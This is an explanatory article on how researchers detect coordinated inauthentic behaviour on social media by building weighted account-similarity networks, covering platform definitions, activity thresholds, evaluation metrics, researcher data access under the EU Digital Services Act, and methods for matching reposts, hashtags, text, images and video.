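# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour on social media with weighted account-similarity networks

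## Coordination, inauthenticity and the idea of comparing accounts

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's name for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are or what they are doing. The company introduced the term in July 2018, after it emerged that a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, had used the platform to interfere in the 2016 American presidential election. Foreign governments, domestic political groups and commercial firms have all run such networks, often as part of an influence operation, an organised effort to sway public discussion through deception.

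A platform that investigates such a group can use data it never publishes. Outside researchers work from public posts and profiles and rarely know who controls an account, but they can see whether many accounts behave alike. Most of their detection methods therefore use a network in which the link between two accounts is weighted by how similarly they behaved. The weight is a proxy for coordination, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

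### Why one account at a time is not enough

Every Twitter account has a handle, a changeable name that other users see. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, pointed out that one account changing its handle may be normal, but a group of accounts passing the same handles around is unlikely to be a coincidence. They searched for handles used by more than one account in a log of 54 million records of Twitter accounts and their handles at the time. In March 2017, 23 different accounts took the handle @GullyMN49 within five days. The handle had made the news in 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers guessed that somebody was trying to keep the persona alive after complaints to Twitter. Another six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as political fundraisers to try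 to take money from both sides.

Text can give the same kind of evidence. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) recounts how, after the 2020 American election, a data scientist noticed a tweet whose writer claimed to be moving to Pakistan and divorcing a partner for voting for Joe Biden. On its own this was an odd personal story, but dozens of accounts had posted much the same story with other destinations. The accounts were not automated. Comparing them revealed the copying, but Weber and Neumann could not tell whether it was an operation meant to damage trust in the election or a group of people sharing a joke.

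The usual methods, which judge one account or post at a time, would have missed most of this. Bot detectors score an account for signs of automation, but Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and human-run accounts working together in the same campaigns. Fact-checkers look at content, but Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters had posted it.

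### What the definitions require

Facebook's first written definition, given by Gleicher (2018) in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, covered people or organisations that jointly set up accounts and pages "to mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing". In October 2019 the company tightened the definition to several accounts, pages, groups or events acting together to mislead people or Facebook itself, "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy page preserves this wording, along with a list of the deceptions that count: those about identity, purpose or origin, about popularity, about the source of content, or to escape enforcement.

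The fake-account clause affects which coordinated campaigns Facebook acts on. In June 2020 many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that they did not plan to attend. The rally's organisers expected a large crowd, but rows of seats were empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers had neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook's users.

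Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed the wording again. The current policy requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". An intermediate version also required them to aim primarily at manipulating public debate, but Meta dropped that condition. Its definition of inauthentic behaviour in general now refers to a network "controlled by the same individual or individuals". The platform's definition therefore depends on who controls the accounts and whether their identities are real, which public posts seldom reveal.

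Academic researchers have mostly defined coordination by what they can measure. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, lists definitions based on exceptional similarity between users, "anomalous levels of coincidental behavior" and a "surprising lack of independence". A few definitions mention shared intent. Mannocci and colleagues object that each definition seems to follow from the detection technique used, so what counts as coordination varies with the tool. They divide coordination into actors, actions and intent. Actors can misrepresent themselves and hide their intent, but their actions are usually visible, so most detection methods start from actions.

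Coordination and inauthenticity can each occur without the other. Activists who agree to post a hashtag at a set hour, under their own names, coordinate without deceiving anybody. A person can also deceive without coordinating, by running a single account under an invented identity. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sock puppet (a false persona) that posts daily political satire. A similarity network may well group the activists into a tight cluster, but it cannot pick out the sock puppet, because its operator runs no second account that would resemble it.

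Mannocci and colleagues propose four dimensions for telling instances of coordination apart:

- Authenticity is the degree to which the actors are genuine and open about themselves. Grassroots movements sit at one end, networks of bots and trolls at the other.
- Harmfulness is separate from authenticity. Hate groups may campaign quite openly, while many participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from government surveillance and, in the surveyors' judgement, did little harm.
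- Orchestration is the amount of planning. One operator may command a whole botnet. The retail investors who drove up GameStop's share price in January 2021 organised themselves on Reddit, and a viral trend may involve no planning at all.
- Change over time, which the survey calls time-variance, separates spammers who repeat a fixed routine from state campaigns that alter their topics and tactics over years.

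People disagree about where cases fall on these scales. Mannocci and colleagues class the anonymous protesters as inauthentic. Malkamäki and colleagues don't count hiding one's identity as misrepresentation unless the person also pretends to be somebody else. Harm depends even more on the observer, since a boycott's organisers and the company they target see it differently.

### From shared items to a network of accounts

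A network consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a weighted network, every edge also has a number, its weight. The method uses two networks and derives one from the other.

An account-item network has two sorts of node: accounts, and the items they used. An item is one concrete thing, such as a particular post, link, image or hashtag, and the kind of behaviour it belongs to (reposting, say, or sharing links) is a trace. Edges run only between an account and an item, never between two accounts or two items, and mathematicians call such a network bipartite. Suppose that four accounts have posted five links:

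| Account | Links it posted |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4 |
| D | 5 |

The analyst then projects this network onto the accounts, removing the items and joining any two accounts that had an item in common. The result is a similarity network, which many papers call a coordination network. A co-action is a match in which two accounts do the same thing to the same item. Under the simplest rule, the weight of an edge is proportional to the number of co-actions. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) describes this as the general practice. Counting co-actions here gives the edge between A and B a weight of 3. C has edges of weight 1 to A and B, both because of link 3, and D has no edges.

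Raw counts can mislead even in this small example. If link 3 leads to the day's biggest news story, C's two edges are almost no evidence of coordination. The edge between A and B is much stronger evidence than its weight of 3 suggests if links 1 and 2 lead to pages that hardly anyone else has posted.

An edge in a similarity network is an undirected link that the analyst infers between two accounts, which may never have followed, mentioned or answered each other. Edges in follower and interaction networks instead record direct contact, such as a follow, reply, mention or repost, from one account to another. Weber and Neumann call the inferred links latent, or hidden, and note that accounts which spread material covertly will avoid direct connections, so their ties have to be inferred. They add that follower data are hard to collect and soon lose their meaning if the accounts do not keep interacting.

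### The assumption underneath

Treating an edge as a sign of coordination assumes that people who act independently seldom behave very similarly. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, place this assumption at the core of all coordination detection. Pacheco and colleagues are more cautious, assuming only that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other".

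The method also assumes the converse, that accounts under common direction behave alike. This is less obvious, because a competent operation would want its accounts to look different. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation from political science. In astroturfing campaigns, participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting on their own. The organisers want original, convincing posts, but the people they hire want to finish their shifts, and the organisers cannot easily check how much effort went into each persona. The workers therefore save effort by posting identical messages from many accounts within a short time. Across the campaigns studied, on average 74% of the accounts had posted or reposted the same message as another campaign account at nearly the same time. The paper compares them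 with participants in #allesindenArm, a German hashtag used to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, who coordinated openly to some extent but matched one another's messages about as rarely as random users did.

That is decent support for the assumption, but only for one strict kind of similarity, posting the same message at almost the same moment. The assumption is harder to defend for looser kinds. Two strangers who follow the same news will repost some of the same popular posts, and the overlap grows as they repost more, a point Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) stress in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. Weber and Neumann describe their target as behaviour that is typical in nature but "anomalous in degree". Most of the technical work goes into deciding what degree is anomalous. Even a clear anomaly is evidence of coordination but not, by itself, of deception.

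### The steps in order

Pacheco and colleagues list eight steps, which reduce to six.

1. Select the accounts and the trace. The starting point is a conjecture about what the suspected accounts are doing. Accounts with too little activity for a reliable comparison drop out here.
2. Compare the accounts, which means deciding when two actions count as the same and building the account-item network.
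3. Weight the edges, so that each number reflects how strongly two accounts resemble each other.
4. Filter out the edges that are too weak to be suspicious.
5. Group the remaining accounts into communities, sets of accounts with stronger links to one another than to the rest of the network.
6. Interpret the groups by reading what the accounts posted. Pacheco and colleagues recommend manual inspection, since a cluster alone does not reveal whether its members are malicious or automated.

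The conjecture in the first step limits what the later steps can detect. An analyst who suspects that a group is promoting a website will collect shared links and miss accounts that only copy one another's images. Some methods replace or supplement the fifth step by scoring all accounts and ranking them from most to least suspicious.

### Labelled campaigns and control accounts

To test whether the steps work, researchers need cases where the answer is already known. Twitter began supplying them in October 2018, when it released more than 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts it tied to the Internet Research Agency and 770 it thought might come from Iran. It later decided it had wrongly assigned 228 accounts to Russia and linked them to Venezuela instead. By early 2022 the company, now X, had published 37 datasets from 17 countries, with over 200 million posts. After that, it shared new datasets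 only with approved researchers.

Most of the field tests its methods on these labelled campaigns. A label means that the platform attributed the account to an operation, using public and private signals. In June 2019 Twitter said that it released a dataset only when it had clear, verifiable links between the accounts and a state-affiliated actor. The labels do not record which accounts worked together, so researchers can use them to check whether a method classifies an account correctly, but not whether an edge between two accounts is correct.

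A test also needs accounts that were not part of the operation. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, assembled such control accounts for 26 campaigns that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors. For every hashtag an operation's accounts had used, they searched for other accounts that had used it on the same date, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. The result was more than 13 million posts by about 303,000 accounts.

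Matching by topic and date makes the test harder and more realistic. Some earlier researchers had compared operations with academics and members of the US Congress and British Parliament. Schoch and colleagues objected that such people are not the audience an operation tries to blend into, and that staff often run politicians' accounts. One fault of the hashtag method is that a control group may contain spammers who are coordinating.

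### Precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a method ranks ten accounts from most to least suspicious. Four are labelled (L) and six are controls (C), and the order is L, L, C, L, C, C, L, C, C, C. The analyst flags the top five.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are labelled, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of labelled accounts that the analyst flagged, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Both depend on how many accounts the analyst flags. Flagging only the top two would raise precision to 1 and cut recall to 0.50.

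AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a stopping point. It is the chance that a randomly chosen labelled account ranks above a randomly chosen control. Four labelled accounts and six controls make 24 pairs. The labelled accounts in first and second place each rank above all six controls, the one in fourth place ranks above five, and the one in seventh place ranks above three. The labelled account therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83. Random ordering would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

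A method can have a good AUC but poor precision when controls are numerous. If the example had ten times as many controls, distributed in the ranking as before, AUC would stay at 0.83 and recall at 0.75. But the analyst would flag 20 controls along with the same 3 labelled accounts, and precision would fall to 3/23, or 0.13. Real datasets are often more imbalanced than that. For the Cuban campaign, Seckin and colleagues have 503 labelled accounts and 30,099 controls. This is why Silva and colleagues report both the AUC and the precision among the hundred accounts that their method ranks as most suspicious.

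## Choosing which accounts to compare

An account that the analyst leaves out cannot appear in the final network, however closely it copied others. The analyst therefore has to guess at the start what the operation's accounts talk about, how much they post and when. Selection usually has two stages. The analyst first collects posts by some rule, called the collection frame, and then narrows the accounts behind those posts to a set that is small enough and active enough to compare.

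### The collection frame

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) used Twitter data from 12 November to 12 December 2019, collected in two ways. The first gathered tweets with any of 13 popular hashtags, of which three were neutral (such as #GE2019), six favoured Labour and four favoured the Conservatives. The second gathered everything posted by the official accounts of the two parties and their leaders, Jeremy Corbyn and Boris Johnson, along with the reposts and replies they received. With quoted posts added, the collection held 11,264,820 tweets by 1,179,659 accounts.

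The hashtags alone brought in 668,312 accounts. The other 511,000 or so, 43% of the total, are in the data only because they reposted or replied to one of the four official accounts or appeared through a quoted post. The second rule was skewed towards Corbyn, whose posts accounted for 1.76 million of the 2.52 million reposts it gathered. Neither list included a hashtag or account for the Scottish National Party or the Liberal Democrats, so their supporters mostly entered the data by using a neutral hashtag or engaging with one of the two big parties.

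An analyst can also start from keywords, from all the followers of a prominent account, or from accounts that already look suspicious. Mannocci and colleagues add location, timing and position in the network, and note that analysts can combine criteria. Each method can miss relevant accounts. For example, a keyword search misses posts that contain only a picture, and a follower list misses covert accounts that avoid following one another's targets.

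The sampling frame can also make accounts look similar. All accounts that entered the British data through #GE2019 share that hashtag. If Nizzoli and colleagues had compared accounts by hashtag, #GE2019 alone would have linked all 436,356 of its users to one another, creating about 95 billion edges. They compared reposts instead, but accounts in a topical collection are all discussing the same subject, so some overlap is normal whichever trace is used.

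### The number of pairs

N accounts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each account pairs with N − 1 others and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice. Four accounts make 6 pairs and eight make 28. For large sets, doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

The 1,179,659 accounts in the British data make about 696 billion pairs. Nizzoli and colleagues kept only the top 1% by number of reposts, which they call superspreaders. These 10,782 accounts make about 58 million pairs. A program comparing a million pairs a second would need eight days for all the accounts and less than a minute for the superspreaders.

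That arithmetic gives an upper limit on the number of pairs to compare. Two accounts with no item in common have a similarity of zero, and a well-written program skips them by going through the items and pairing up the users of each. Most of the computation then comes from popular items. A single post that 10,000 accounts reposted yields about 50 million pairs, nearly as many as the whole superspreader group contains.

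Another advantage of this kind of narrowing is that it loses few of the busiest accounts' posts. The 10,782 superspreaders made 39% of all the tweets and 44.2% of the reposts, averaging about 407 tweets each in a month, against fewer than six for everyone else. Mannocci and colleagues also justify the practice in general on the grounds that a small fraction of users accounts for most of the activity, especially the harmful kind. They cite eight studies that begin with the heaviest reposters and three that begin with super-producers, the accounts that write the most original posts.

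The choice between reposters and producers should depend on the trace being studied. Ranking by reposts makes sense for a study of co-reposting, since an account that never reposts has nothing to compare. But a group of accounts that pasted the same text into hundreds of original tweets and reposted little would have been absent from the British network, so an analyst looking for copied text would have to rank accounts by original posts.

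A percentile cutoff also makes each account's inclusion depend on how active the other accounts were. An account with 80 reposts might qualify in a quiet discussion but miss the cut during an election. The most prolific sharers are an unrepresentative sample. In an election, they include many sincere enthusiasts, who repost much the same material as each other. Most of the groups that Nizzoli and colleagues found were party supporters and campaigners.

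### What activity thresholds discard

Many researchers set a fixed minimum instead, the activity threshold. Silva and colleagues, who compare accounts on reposts, hashtags and links, run three filters separately for each trace:

1. An account must have at least 10 posts that use the trace. Hashtags and links count only in original posts.
2. At least 10 different accounts must have used an item.
3. An account must have used at least 10 different items among those that survived the second filter.

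They apply the filters once, in this order, and keep an account if it passes them on at least one trace. An account that posted the same link 200 times passes the first filter but fails the third. So does an account that reposted 40 different posts if only eight of them were popular enough to be kept.

The second filter, an item threshold, makes the network smaller but hides small teams that push obscure material. Suppose eight accounts keep sharing pages that nobody else links to. This overlap is about the strongest evidence that shared links can give, but the filter deletes all of those links before anyone computes a similarity. The team stays visible only through the more popular things its members also share.

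Silva and colleagues report how many accounts survived in each of nine labelled campaigns. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Campaign | Labelled accounts | Kept | Control accounts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 503 | 428 (85%) | 30,099 | 1,505 (5%) |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 (82%) | 2,240 | 113 (5%) |
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 (82%) | 6,327 | 104 (2%) |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 (77%) | 10,545 | 450 (4%) |
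| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 (71%) | 16,885 | 700 (4%) |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 (47%) | 5,015 | 416 (8%) |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 (29%) | 21,137 | 358 (2%) |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 (18%) | 42,120 | 1,106 (3%) |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 (9%) | 7,612 | 283 (4%) |

About half of the labelled accounts across the nine campaigns passed the filter. It kept nearly all of the Cuban operation but only 227 of Iran 4's 2,519 accounts, so even a perfect ranking of those 227 could reach a recall of only 0.09 against the whole campaign. Silva and colleagues evaluate their method only on accounts that passed, so their scores measure how well it sorts those accounts. They also required each campaign to have at least 50 labelled accounts and 50 controls after filtering, and only nine of the 26 campaigns in the collection qualified.

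Only 3.5% of the control accounts passed the filter, a far smaller share than of the labelled accounts. There were roughly 14 controls for every labelled account before filtering, and the two groups were almost equal in size afterwards. In the filtered Venezuelan data, 475 of the 579 accounts are labelled, so an analyst who flagged accounts at random would reach a precision of about 0.82. Part of the gap in pass rates probably arises because the control accounts' posts come only from matching days, while the platform's releases can cover months or years of an operation account's posts, an advantage that a real search would not have.

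### Accounts that post once

Thresholds work worst against operators who treat their accounts as disposable. Mannocci and colleagues describe campaigns that create accounts for one short burst of activity and then abandon them. A recent wave of Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation known for cloning news websites, used such accounts alongside busier ones. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, traces that wave across X in the weeks before the American midterms and the Israeli election.

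More than 50 seed accounts, all registered on 6 and 7 September 2026, posed as Israelis and French voters. Each posted once between 7 and 9 October, and the posts came in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts an estimated 150,000 times or more. The operators had created most of these amplifiers in bulk on 5 October. Each amplifier posted about once every 14 minutes, slowly enough to look normal on its own, but together they produced about 80 quote-posts a minute.

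A seed account with one post can never reach a minimum of ten, but an amplifier reaches it in a little over two hours if the analyst has collected the account and treats quoting as a trace. The operators made the amplifiers hard to collect. The amplifiers added no text to their quotes and posted them as replies under popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, so a keyword search misses them. A frame that started with a few seed accounts and collected every quote of their posts would have caught the amplifiers, much as the British study collected every repost of the party leaders.

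In that case, the amplifiers would be the accounts in the account-item network and the seed posts would be the items, so anyone who inspected the resulting cluster would immediately see which posts its members had been promoting. The data would have to be collected quickly, though. By 10 October, X had suspended so many amplifiers that only about 38,000 of the quotes, roughly a quarter of the estimated total, were still visible on the seed posts.

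Excluding accounts with only one post makes statistical sense because many similarity measures express the overlap between two accounts relative to each account's total activity. Two accounts that each reposted only the same single post therefore get the same top score as two accounts whose 300 reposts all match. If 5,000 casual users each reposted only one viral post, they would form about 12.5 million perfect pairs, none of which would be evidence of coordination. With ten different items per account, a complete match by accident is far less likely.

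Leaving out accounts below the activity threshold is reasonable because the method can't judge inactive accounts, but that doesn't show they are independent. The evidence against the Doppelgänger seeds was of a different kind. They had registered within two days of each other and posted in bursts timed to the second, and many of their links led through the same redirect server to three cloned news sites. Alethea found that the operators had registered two of those sites' addresses seven seconds apart. An analyst who reports how many accounts a threshold removed, and checks a sample of them for this kind of evidence, can at least tell whether the network is missing a few accounts or most of a campaign.

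Losing the seeds would make a study of the operation's size or organisation wrong. It might matter little for a study of the operation's reach, because Alethea judged that no single post had drawn much authentic engagement.

### Who can get the posts

All of this requires access to the posts, which has become harder to get since the British study. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. A British taskforce whose report she led found in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

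X has replaced two flat rates of $200 and $5,000 for its API with a pay-per-use plan (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Subscribers can read at most 3 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more must move to the Enterprise plan. PostEverywhere, which sells scheduling software, gives the price as $0.005 per post read. At that rate, the 11.3 million tweets that the British election study collected in one month would cost about $56,000 and use up nearly four monthly allowances.

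A quota on posts harms a similarity network more than it harms most other research. A random tenth of the posts is enough to estimate how many tweets mention a party. But a co-action is visible only if both accounts' posts are in the sample, and the chance of that is one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). The sample also cuts each account's recorded activity to about a tenth, so an account with 50 reposts appears to have about five and drops below a threshold of ten. It is usually better to collect a narrow topic completely than a broad one thinly, but the analyst must then guess the right topic.

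Access to data from Meta and TikTok depends more on approval than on price. Researchers must apply successfully to use Meta's Content Library, the successor to CrowdTangle, and TikTok has a similar arrangement for its Research Tools. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made it burdensome for researchers to request public data, according to RTTNews. Meta disputed the findings. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access and that looser safeguards would bring the Digital Services Act into conflict with European privacy law. Meta has since accepted binding obligations in the same case on tools for reporting posts and complaining about moderation. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November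 2026, describes these obligations but does not settle researcher access.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers two routes to data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. There are about 25 such services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*), including Reddit, which joined the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). One route, Article 40(12), covers public data, which is what a similarity network needs. The other opens platforms' internal data to researchers vetted by national regulators, under rules that the European Commission published in July 2025. By the Commission's count, regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, so few studies can have used this route yet.

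The case against X was the first real test of the public-data route. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures under Article 40(12) (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). Under the decision, a platform may not use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). Researchers must still be studying a systemic risk in the EU. Doppelgänger's posts about the French presidential race would easily qualify. Its posts aimed at American voters are a less obvious case, although the Commission rejected X's narrow reading of the term.

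In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which includes free access to public data for researchers and quicker decisions on their applications. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry it out (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). The national regulators' joint board had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). Elon Musk, X's owner, is also trying to have the fine overturned, with the support of the United States government (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Until X carries out the plan, a researcher without a large budget or an approved application will find it difficult to repeat the British study on a current election.

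## Deciding what counts as the same behaviour

After collecting the posts, the analyst needs a rule for when two actions match. A rule that accepts only exact copies misses an operator who changes one word, while a loose rule connects strangers who share an opinion. The choice is easy for some traces because the platform gives every post and account an identifier. Text, pictures and sound have no such identifier, so the analyst has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

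### The main traces

Each of the common traces can expose a particular tactic, but ordinary users also do things that leave the same pattern.

| Trace | What has to match | Tactic it can expose | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | The original post's identifier | Many accounts inflating one source's audience | Fans of one politician reposting the same popular posts |
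| Links | The web address, or only its domain | Driving visitors to a website or false news outlet | Readers sharing the day's main story |
| Hashtag sequences | The same hashtags in the same order | Steering posts into the searches and feeds of a chosen audience | Party members using the party's agreed hashtags |
| Text | The same or nearly the same wording | Handing one script to many accounts | Share buttons, quotations and petition templates |
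| Images | The same picture, perhaps lightly edited | Distributing ready-made propaganda | People passing on a popular meme |
| Account names | A handle that several accounts have used | Impersonation, or keeping a banned persona alive | Somebody taking a name that its owner gave up |
| Posting times | Posts in the same short interval | Running many accounts with one program | Viewers reacting to a debate or a goal |

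A news site's share button fills in the same headline and link for everyone who presses it, so thousands of independent readers can publish identical posts. Pacheco and colleagues name this as a source of false positives and conclude that similar content is not enough to establish coordination.

### Five case studies on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tested five traces on Twitter data, mostly from 2017 to 2019. In each study they set a minimum amount of activity and then kept either all the edges or only the heaviest. Later researchers have borrowed many of their settings.

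| Trace | Data | Minimum per account | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Log with 1.9 million handles | 10 log entries | All |
| Images | Hong Kong protests of 2019; 2,945 accounts | 5 posts with images | Top 1% |
| Hashtag sequences | American midterms, October to December 2018 | 5 posts and 5 different hashtags in a day | All |
| Reposts | The White Helmets in Syria, April 2018 to March 2019; 11,669 accounts | 10 reposts | Top 0.5% |
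| Posting times | 25 cryptocurrencies, January 2017 to January 2019; 887,239 accounts | 8 posts | Top 0.5% |

**Account names.** A mention in an old tweet links to whoever holds the handle now, so an account that takes over a handle also gets the clicks on earlier mentions. The search for shared handles produced a network of 7,879 accounts. In some parts of the network, a central account had swapped handles with many others. Typically, a handle moved to the central account and later went back, which happened 12 times as often in these star-shaped groups as elsewhere. The researchers interpreted this as name hijacking, in which the owner presumably paid to recover the handle.

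The largest component, a set of accounts all connected through some chain of edges, had 722 accounts sharing 181 handles. An algorithm divided it into 13 subgroups, which might be separate campaigns by the same people, but the researchers left that question open. An account can join a component by sharing a handle with only one member, so the component's size is weak evidence that all 722 accounts worked together.

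**Images.** The Hong Kong data came from tweets with at least one of about two dozen protest hashtags in six languages. The researchers discarded reposts, because these trivially repeat the same pictures, and kept 31,772 tweets containing images. They found three clusters with 315 accounts in total. One cluster supported the protests and posted pictures with English text, while the other two opposed them and used Chinese text.

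To detect coordination through hashtags, the researchers assumed that operators would reword their messages with a language model such as GPT-2 but keep the hashtags, which determine who sees a post. For each day, they listed every account's hashtags in order and linked accounts with identical lists. This produced 617 daily instances of coordination involving 1,809 accounts.

On 22 October 2018 alone there were 32 groups. The largest consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. These accounts were certainly acting together, but many may have belonged to sincere supporters of gun control who had signed up for the app. The smallest groups were pairs, one of which promoted an online casino.

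**Reposts.** During the Syrian civil war, disinformation campaigns that reports have traced to Russian sources targeted the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation. One group in the network reposted messages supporting the organisation, and another reposted attacks on it. When the researchers checked accounts by hand, precision was high whatever activity threshold they chose. They explained that any accounts sharing many reposts were suspicious in this context. This makes the check rather circular, since they used the same overlap to create the edges and to judge whether the edges were correct.

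**Posting times.** The cryptocurrency study looked for "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a coin they own and then sell it. The researchers compared accounts by the 30-minute intervals in which they had posted. Several clusters of accounts were promoting coins. Between 15 and 21 December 2017, the prices of three of these coins rose sharply after bursts of synchronised tweets, but the whole market was volatile and the researchers could not show that the tweets caused the rises. Many other clusters were also coordinated but belonged to spammers or advertisers with no connection to cryptocurrency, so posting times could not distinguish one kind of coordination from another.

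### Requiring several matches at once

A compound trace counts two actions as a match only if several features agree. The hashtag study used one, requiring accounts to post the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. Five hashtags can be arranged in 120 orders, so two people who independently chose the same five and arranged them at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing the same sequence. Real users don't arrange hashtags at random, and they often copy each other's, so a matching order is weaker evidence than this figure suggests, but it still adds some.

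Schoch and colleagues' test for astroturfing was also compound, since it required the same message at nearly the same time.

Requiring posts to match in a second way helps only if the innocent explanation for the first match would not also produce the second. A share button supplies both the wording and the link, so requiring both to match adds little to requiring either alone. Requiring posts to match in wording and time works better, because readers press the button at different moments, except perhaps when a story has just broken.

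With exact matching, an operator can avoid detection by changing any one element. To address this, Pacheco and colleagues also matched slightly different hashtag sequences and got similar results. That is reassuring for 2018, but the accounts then had little reason to shuffle their hashtags.

### Inexact matching for text

To match reworded text, analysts mostly compare meanings with the help of a language model. The procedure of Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, is typical:

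1. Clean the text by removing punctuation, emojis, links and very common words, and discard anything shorter than four words.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A multilingual model does this across languages.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The top is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths.
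4. Accept the pair as a match if the similarity reaches a cut-off, here 0.7, a value that earlier studies had used.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose that "Vote for Smith on Tuesday" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), "Smith needs your vote this Tuesday" has (2, 2, 1), and "Smith cancelled Tuesday's rally" has (1, −2, 2). All three have length 3. The first two have a cosine similarity of (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89, which is a match. The first and last have a similarity of (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44, which is not a match, even though they share two words.

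The right cut-off depends on the model, because each model distributes its scores differently. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026), a comparison of operations before and after generative AI, uses 0.82 with another multilingual model, to allow for paraphrase while keeping each group of tweets close in meaning. A cut-off of 0.82 is not necessarily stricter than 0.7 when the two are used with different models.

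Inexact matching also complicates the account-item network, because similar texts can't be divided into items as neatly as links can. Text A may resemble B, and B resemble C, while the similarity between A and C falls below the cut-off. Luceri and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing texts pair by pair and directly linking the accounts that posted them. The alternative is to cluster similar texts, as *Amplification to Synthesis* does in part, and then treat each cluster as an item.

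A more basic difficulty is that embeddings measure meaning, and people who agree often write posts that mean the same thing. Two accounts that post the same long sentence word for word probably didn't write it independently, but two accounts could easily post "vote for Smith" without any connection between them. The usefulness of embeddings therefore depends on how much similar material independent users produce.

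### Inexact matching for pictures

Twitter gave every uploaded picture a new address, even if somebody had already posted the same file, so Pacheco and colleagues had to compare the pictures themselves. A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three brightness levels from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The researchers split each colour's range into 128 bins, each two levels wide, and recorded how the pixels were distributed over them. This gave 128 numbers per colour, 384 in all, and they counted two pictures as the same item if all 384 matched.

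This colour histogram ignores where in the picture each colour appears, so a mirror image has the same histogram as the original. Slightly edited copies can also match. In the group that supported the Hong Kong protests, 59 image addresses had the same histogram, although some of the pictures differed a little in brightness or cropping. An edit that moves many pixels into other bins, such as a strong colour filter, breaks the match. Wider bins would tolerate more editing but would also match more unrelated pictures, which the researchers preferred to avoid.

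### Carrying the method to video

A video combines pictures, speech, music and a written description, and TikTok encourages people to reuse one another's material. A duet shows somebody's video beside the user's own, and a stitch plays a clip from it before the user's contribution. The same recording can therefore reappear in many forms. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, set out what each form of reuse is certain to preserve:

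| Reuse | Sound | TikTok's music identifier | Picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repost | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Download and new upload | Same | May change | Same | May change |
| Duet | Same | Same | Partly | May change |
| Stitch | Partly | May change | Partly | May change |

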